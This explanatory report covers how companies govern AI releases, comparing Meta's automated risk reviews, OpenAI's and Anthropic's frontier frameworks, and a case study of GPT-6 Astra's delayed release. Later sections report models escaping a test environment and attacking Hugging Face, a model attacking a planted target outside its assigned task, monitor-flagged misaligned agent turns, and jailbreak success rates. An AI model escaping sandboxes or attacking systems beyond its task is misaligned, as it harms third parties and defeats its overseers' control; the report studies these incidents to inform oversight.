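Meta has gone further than Microsoft, which uses software to decide which requirements apply. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before product teams could send it to billions of users. Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risk areas and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new risks or where the team wants more feedback, but no longer by default. The documents indicated that Meta was considering automating reviews even for AI safety, risks to young people,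 violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

Meta said the change was meant to simplify decision-making. It said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audits those decisions, and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, later disputed the report in an interview described in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. Sherman said that AI was not making risk decisions at Meta. He said people write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them so that nobody has to remember them. Anything the software flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the disagreement is mostly about how much judgement the process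 leaves to people.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former employee thought moving faster was almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of each launch regularly finds problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. Krieger thought some automation could be useful. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automation was necessary for a company that wants both speed and quality, as long as people check the system.

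Sherman's argument works well for data deletion, where a written rule can settle the question and a busy reviewer might forget the rule. It is weaker for harms that nobody has written a rule about. A chatbot that encouraged emotional reliance in early 2025 could have met every written requirement at a company that had not yet thought of the problem. A human reviewer might also have missed it, but could have asked an unexpected question. The software also depends on the product team's description of its own product, and Krieger's point about incentives matters most there.

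A company that automates triage can measure how often the software makes mistakes. If the software clears 900 launches a year and reviewers recheck 100 at random without finding a mistake, the upper end of the Wilson interval is still 3.7%, or about 33 launches. Rechecking several hundred would narrow the range but requires experienced staff. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Meta had cut roles in its risk organisation because technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100. The cuts may have removed only routine work, but the people who did it were also the obvious candidates to audit the software.

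By March 2026, Meta (2026) was describing a company-wide Risk Review programme "with AI at its core", which it said identified risks earlier and applied safeguards more consistently. The gain in consistency is plausible, but the share of automated clearances that human auditors later reversed would be better evidence than Meta's own statement. Meta could also compare regions, since its 2025 announcement kept decisions about products and data for EU users with its headquarters in Ireland.

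Adding a human reviewer at the end of an automated process may not help much if the reviewer agrees with everything. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports a study in which 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, with and without AI assistance. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with assistance. But they also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, and when an AI detector flagged a failure, they chose the same category 96% of the time. The participants were students with 12 minutes for each version of the task, so professional reviewers may do better. A company can check its own reviewers by recording how often they change what the software proposes.

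### How findings travel from day to day

The same study is one of the few sources on what happens to findings inside a company between the test and the decision. It is based on only four interviews of about an hour each, three with governance, risk or compliance staff and one with a research scientist. Only the compliance lead mentioned tickets, a governance platform and quarterly reports. The study covers a single e-commerce platform, and other companies may work quite differently.

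A ticket is an entry in the software a company uses to assign and track work, so it suits a finding that an engineer has to fix. A governance platform is a shared register of AI systems, risks and controls, where reviewers can see whether the same failure keeps coming back. A quarterly report shows leaders the overall pattern but is too slow for a release decision. If an evaluator finds a problem in the first week of a quarter, leaders may read about it twelve weeks later, when the product is already in use. Severe findings therefore need to go directly to the person who decides on the release.

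The interviewees also disagreed about which findings deserved attention first. When the researchers showed them a dashboard of the students' results, the program manager started with the largest category of failures and asked whether the model was at fault or a moderation filter was missing. The compliance lead would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare they were. The risk lead looked at severity before frequency. The scientist wanted to know who had done the testing and what the label "safety" covered. With the invented chatbot, a reviewer who sorts by volume might never reach the three replies about methods, which a reviewer who sorts by severity would read first. Both approaches are defensible, so the company has to write down which findings are escalated automatically.

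They agreed more about what should happen after a fix. The compliance lead wanted to replay the attack to see whether it still worked, and the program manager described a cycle of testing, fixing, rerunning and comparing. This is only possible if the ticket contains the whole conversation and the details of the test. The researchers add that the company should record which version of any automated grader it used, because otherwise a drop in failures may only mean that someone changed the grader. It would be sensible to keep each ticket open until the original test has passed on the new version.

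### What NIST and ISO supply

Microsoft says it aligns its process with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. Google (2025) arranged its responsible AI report under the framework's four functions. For the chatbot, the company would do the following under each function.

- Govern: decide who owns the risk, who can stop a launch and how much risk the company will tolerate.
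- Map: establish what the chatbot is for, who uses it and what could go wrong, which is the job of the intake form.
- Measure: run the self-harm test and estimate the failure rate.
- Manage: add safeguards, decide whether to go ahead, record the remaining risk and watch the product after launch.

Microsoft presents release as a separate step after these four, with its own reviews. This change is useful because NIST covers the decision to proceed within the other functions, and a company that follows the headings literally could end up with good measurements but no clear point at which to decide on release. NIST also leaves each company to set its own tolerance for risk, so the framework doesn't help a company decide whether 1% is the right limit for unsafe replies.

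ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, covers similar ground, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. A company that adopts it sets up an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which it controls its AI work. The company must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls and justify leaving any out, carry out internal audits, have senior management review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

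The certificate shows a buyer that the company has a management system and that auditors found it in working order. This is useful, particularly with a small supplier whose procedures nobody else has examined. But the certificate doesn't show that a particular chatbot passed a particular test. Two companies could both be certified while one allows 1% unsafe replies and the other allows 5%, provided each follows its own procedure. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or offices. A careful buyer would ask for its scope, the list of controls the company left out, and the auditors' most recent objections.

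### Building on another company's model

A company that builds its product on another developer's model can use that developer's findings, but it has to work out which still apply to its product.

Microsoft's Standard now has a chapter on finished AI applications from other companies. Teams start with the developer's documentation on intended uses, limitations and likely misuse, and check whether their own use is sensitive or restricted. They may also look at how the application handles self-harm content and what monitoring it offers. Then they assess the risks of their own use, and record the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. They also write an incident plan and, where they can, work with the developer on faults. When Microsoft builds its own product, it follows its rules for developers instead, even if the product contains someone else's model.

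Findings do not automatically carry over, even within one company. After Microsoft's model team finished testing the image generator MAI-Image-2, another round of tests before its release on Foundry, the company's platform for outside developers, led to stricter filters for pictures involving children. Bing Image Creator then got its own checks on prompts and finished pictures.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on the model behind the invented chatbot, but gets the model without the filter. The relevant failure rate is then 3.0% rather than 0.7%, and its customers will ask about medicines and doses, which is close to the topic of the worst replies. The pharmacy cannot rely on the developer's decision that the product was safe enough to launch, but it can still use much of the developer's other work. It can learn that questions about methods are a weak point, reuse the scoring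 policy and perhaps the prompts, and see which languages and age groups nobody tested.

The pharmacy therefore needs to test the finished assistant itself, with its own instructions and filters in place. This test can be smaller than the developer's if it concentrates on medicines and on the groups the developer left out. The pharmacy should also ask for a contract that requires the developer to give notice before changing the model, so that the pharmacy can rerun the test before customers use the new version.

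## Release decisions at the frontier laboratories

Before selling access to anyone, the company that trained the pharmacy's model must also judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack critical computer systems, or could itself act against the people running it, and decide whether to release it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed procedures for this. In both, experts write up the evidence and the chief executive decides, alone at OpenAI and jointly with one other officer at Anthropic. The procedures differ in timing, what the reviewers can stop, and how much weight a company may give to its rivals' models.

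### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release. The framework also covers AI agents that greatly extend what OpenAI's systems can do, even if only staff will use them, and big changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. The group is made up of company leaders from several departments and advises the chief executive on releases.

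OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly adds to an existing danger, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

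Before a release, OpenAI's staff run scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of skills that a dangerous project would require. For each test, they set an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

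Suppose the indicative threshold on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is 70%. OpenAI's staff put the new model's score in a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to read it, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group. If the model scored 60%, the group can conclude that it is not High and recommend nothing further. If it scored 74%, the group can conclude that it is High and recommend the corresponding safeguards. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, red-teaming by specialists or a test by an outside organisation. The score does not bind the group, whose members weigh all the evidence, including how sound the test was. This leaves some room to explain away an unwelcome result, but OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct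 evidence that they had.

If the model is rated High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk, and any notable gaps in the information. For malicious users, staff can argue that the model will not help them even when they try to trick it, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. For a model that might cause harm by itself, they can argue, for instance, that it cannot carry out long tasks alone or that it has no access to the systems it would need. Staff must choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, but dropped that method as flawed. A model that refuses every test question may still answer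 a better-worded one, so a low score was weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its proposals as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still dealing with the risk.

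The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so they owe their seats to the person they advise. That person also chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the group, so that members cannot "filibuster". This is a reasonable way to stop the group from blocking a launch by failing to meet, but it means the chief executive need not wait for a recommendation.

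The board of directors is therefore the main check. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. A reversal works well for a chatbot, because the company can withdraw it from its own servers. It would do little about a model that people have already downloaded, so the committee would need to see the reports before that kind of release. A second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk in the European Union.

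The April 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies another weakness. It calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that the parts on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient. Nobody can measure the rate of a biological attack that has never happened, so OpenAI cannot set a limit like the invented chatbot's 1%. But it could publish the pass marks for individual safeguards, such as how long skilled testers must fail to get past a filter before the company relies on it.

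### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to be still in force. In it, OpenAI wrote that none of its models had Critical abilities and that it expected to update the framework before any did. In August 2026, it found that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had not yet made the update when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical designation. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses the same High and Critical thresholds as the April 2025 version.

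The order matters because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but it had to work out what the standard required when it already had the model. As with the pass mark for the chatbot, people who know the result are in a poor position to set the requirement.

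OpenAI has since added reviews earlier in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides that life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Moving to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. During training, when the company knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

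These reviews fill a gap left by reviews just before release. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent that. However, the Safety Advisory Group's role is less definite than in 2025. OpenAI writes that the group "may" review its determinations, with oversight by the board's committee, whereas under the framework the group reviews the reports for every release within its scope.

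OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

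By November OpenAI had built part of this requirement into its software. According to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A system called Control Room gives every task an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that Control Room permits the task before the model produces output. When someone stops a task, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too.

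OpenAI's rules for dangerous behaviour during training have a similar default. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on duty can therefore stop a training run before they are certain that the breach is real. Uncertainty does not automatically stop a release, and the chief executive decides how to respond to it.

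The 2025 framework does not assign the two reports to a particular team, so it is less clear who now writes them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. TNW repeated the story, then published a denial from OpenAI, which said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different subjects.

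One advantage of this arrangement is that specialists who work near the engineers may notice problems earlier. TNW also points out that a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. But a model that is slightly worrying in two areas may be more worrying overall, so someone has to consider the two assessments together. The head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group could do this, though the group would be doing it late, from finished reports.

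### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic adopted a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models available to the public on a given date, no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or by automating research. In each report, the company describes the threats it considered, the test results and the safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

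A Risk Report goes through four steps.

1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft together with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
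4. They promptly send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect a majority of the board.

The third step has an advantage over OpenAI's published procedure because the comments reach the decision-makers separately from the report. An expert who thinks a test was too easy can expect the chief executive to see the objection even if the authors did not accept it.

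Anthropic publishes these reports on a schedule, so it will often release a new model between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of it at release. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. If a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of the last two kinds, Anthropic has 30 days from reaching that conclusion to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews whether such internal decisions still seem reasonable.

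Under Anthropic's policy, a model that is only slightly better than its predecessor needs no separate analysis, though it still gets a system card. Anthropic compares each new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. Several small improvements might therefore add up to a large one without any of them counting as significant. The next Risk Report should reveal the combined improvement, but it could be up to six months away.

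The four steps apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic does not explicitly extend them to the analyses it publishes between reports. The closest thing to a release gate for an individual model is the Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. A company that copied this policy would do well to also record who approved each release and when.

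Anthropic chose its timetable partly because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months. In its notes on earlier versions, Anthropic (2026) also says that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because the teams were improving their methods. It then extended the interval to six months so that they would not rush. The longer interval seems reasonable for evidence that changes slowly, but it suits release decisions less well because a model may launch between reports.

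### Who can stop a release

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before each release within the framework's scope | Every three to six months, with some single-model analyses in between |
| Who drafts | Staff; the framework names no team | Internal subject experts |
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group, which may ask for outside opinions | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders |
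| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can veto | The board can reverse a decision; the Safety Advisory Group cannot block one | Apparently either of the two who decide; the board and the Trust too, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who is told | The board's safety committee has access; staff can request a summary | The board and the Trust; at least 200 staff see the full report and others a lightly redacted one |

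The position of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer looks stronger than that of OpenAI's advisers, since approval appears to require both the officer and the chief executive. Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree. The officer is also an employee and will usually face the same commercial pressures as the chief executive, though perhaps less directly. The directors and trustees normally hear of a decision only after it is made, so they can notice a pattern across decisions but usually cannot stop a particular launch.

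Wide circulation of reports is a modest extra safeguard at both companies because it gives many informed readers a chance to spot weak arguments. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared full reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It then changed the minimum to 200 people because some of the evidence was too sensitive to share across a growing company.

### When competitors' models count

A company may argue that its release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other companies' models already pose, because similar models are already available. Both companies allow this argument under certain conditions.

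OpenAI may lower its safeguards in one area if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

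A company that relaxes its safeguards can meet the requirement to stay ahead of its rival and still make the world noticeably more dangerous, so the condition on added danger matters more. Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask company A's chatbot for help with a dangerous project, and that its filter lets through 1%. Those it refuses try company B, whose filter lets through 10%. Ten people then get help from A and 99 of the other 990 get it from B, 109 in all. If A relaxes its filter to let through 5%, that is still half the share that B's does, but 50 people now get help from A and 95 from B. The total rises by a third, to 145. The result would change if people could keep asking B until its filter let them through, because then everyone would eventually succeed and A's filter would make no difference. A therefore has to find out how persistent such people are, which is much harder than comparing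 two filters.

OpenAI also considers competitors in ordinary cases. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the four factors it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore influence a recommendation without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and then the rule about public acknowledgement would not apply.

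Anthropic restricts its use of the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a company's own models add little to the risk competitors already pose. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small.

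These are sensible rules, though a lot depends on the words "major role". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will presumably be the first to judge whether the argument plays a major role, and they have a reason to prefer the answer that leaves the decision with them. A simpler rule would require the board's approval whenever a report mentions marginal risk as a reason to proceed.

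A company can argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because a competitor has already released a similar one. The first company to release such a model cannot make this argument, but every later one can, with more examples to cite each time. Each may be right that its own release adds little risk, even though together the releases add a great deal. When companies promise to stay a little safer than the least careful developer, that developer in effect sets their standard.

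### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". The Launch Review forum approves the release itself. The 2025 version also extended the safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI made a similar extension in 2026.

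Meta's first framework, from February 2025, bases its thresholds partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of other tools. Meta would stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and no safeguard could prevent this. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that only matched a dangerous rival might never cross this highest threshold. If a model gave significant help but did not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. A leadership team approves a release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own criteria for which abilities to track.

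xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in August 2025 and published numbers. It would accept a model for release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check a result against a number, which they cannot do with "sufficiently minimize". But a limit of one half is lax, and both figures measure what is easy to count. Neither would reveal much about whether a model could help an expert make a weapon.

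### Promises to pause

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, for how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Nearly all of them failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capability level at which they would pause development. The scores measure only the written frameworks, and a company's actual behaviour could be better or worse. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

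Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on safety, discussed the weakening of pause commitments.

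Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case where a competitor is close behind and careless, which is probably when the pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and that nothing in the policy prevents one.

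A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The definition can also be met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and this seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If developers normally gain a factor of three in a year from more computing power and another factor of three from better methods, their total gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be about 81-fold.

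In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if progress is steady, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI, because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. AI could therefore do most of the research without triggering the delay commitments.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure the result that all would prefer. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

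The argument depends on the empirical claims that competitors would not slow down in response and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic is badly placed to judge either claim impartially, and a rival could make the same claims about itself. In the argument's favor, a company that would break an absolute promise under pressure gains little by making it, and people who relied on the promise would be worse off than if they had known the company would break it. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

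OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that a company can pause under competitive pressure, at least briefly. OpenAI reported that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it went ahead with the measures anyway. The pause is little evidence of whether a company could stop for six months, when investors and customers would have time to leave.

Both companies also argue that fixed rules become outdated. Anthropic found that predefined tests could miss new risks or stop a model that was still far from dangerous, and that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore decided to write a sabotage risk report for every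 clearly more capable model. This was a good use of flexibility because the uncertainty led to more scrutiny.

The same flexibility would let a company decide that an awkward result does not matter. A company can limit this without fixing its tests years in advance. It could let staff change a test or a safeguard before they see the results, and require the board to approve any change afterwards. It could also name the person who declares that a threshold has been crossed, and require someone else to agree before a pause ends.

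## Choosing to release, restrict, delay or hold back

A chief executive who receives a worrying report about a model has several options besides approving or refusing the release, and each needs different evidence. The company can add safeguards, sell the model only to chosen customers, widen access in steps, wait for better evidence, keep the model in the laboratory, or stop training it.

| Decision | What the evidence has to establish | What to settle beforehand |
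|---|---|---|
| Release | The model passes its blocking evaluations, and a named person accepts the residual risk | What would lead the company to withdraw it |
| Release with safeguards | The model is risky without safeguards, but they hold up against people who try to beat them | Who watches the safeguards, and what happens if they fail |
| Limited access | Most of the benefit goes to people the company can identify, and most of the danger comes from everyone else | Who qualifies, and who checks |
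| Staged rollout | The open question is how the model behaves in ordinary use, and early harm would be small, visible and reversible | The failure rates at which access widens or shrinks |
| Delay | A particular test or repair could change the decision | Which test or repair, and by when |
| Hold back | The model fails, and neither safeguards nor restrictions would make up for it | Whether staff may still use it |
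| Stop training | The model could do serious harm inside the company, and the company can't yet contain it | Who can restart, and on what evidence |

Limited access and staged rollouts solve different problems, though people often confuse them. If a company gave the invented chatbot to 1% of users first, it would soon learn how often real conversations go wrong. A staged rollout would be a poor way to find out whether a model helps people build weapons, because even one success would be unacceptable and the company might never hear of it. Limited access suits that danger better, but it would do little about the self-harm finding because the company cannot easily identify the users at risk.

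A company should also need less evidence to slow down than to go ahead. A suspicion of danger is enough to justify waiting a week, but release requires evidence that the danger is absent or under control. OpenAI roughly followed this rule with GPT-6 Astra, at least at first.

### GPT-6 Astra: a delay, then a release

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in this area if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

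Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules and began to monitor every use in which the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. In addition to the two-week pause in training, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued under tighter controls. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

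On 1 September OpenAI went further and judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

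OpenAI therefore relied more on newer flaws and on trials in which its experts supervised the model but could not offer it ideas. In one trial, Astra broke out of a widely used web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

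Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. However, Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a lower rating but did not.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. However, the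 network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### Were the safeguards enough?

In the same announcement of 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The safeguards had to address both misuse by people and unauthorised harmful actions by the model.

For misuse, OpenAI's main figure was that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to trick a model into helping. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts.

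Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. The 91.5% figure also appears to cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds separate abuse classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and bans. A serious attack also takes many successful requests, and OpenAI says it assesses the risk of a whole campaign rather than a single reply. So 91.5% is not the share of attacks that the whole system stops, nor is it a worst case. OpenAI gave no pass mark for this figure, so readers can't easily tell whether 85% would have stopped the release.

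OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Most users got a version with safeguards that could still help with defensive work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it allowed tasks such as secure code review and blocked others, such as creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI limited the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers, and security professionals in its Daybreak programme were to get access later. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

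OpenAI appears to have released Astra without first making the expected update to its Preparedness Framework, since the system card still used the existing definition of Critical. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not supply the missing update, because it describes itself as building on the Preparedness Framework. The people who judged Astra's safeguards therefore applied a general standard, that the risk be "sufficiently" minimised, alongside detailed security rules that OpenAI had written that August.

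OpenAI had changed its standard once before. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the April 2025 framework, the company ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In its public case for Astra, OpenAI relied on its safeguards and did not use the framework's allowance for competitors' releases.

### Alignment claims and AISI's test

OpenAI also described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably does what people intend and respects the limits they set. This mattered for the decision because OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer.

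OpenAI's tests supported the claim. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn in simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target 55% of the time, and Astra never did.

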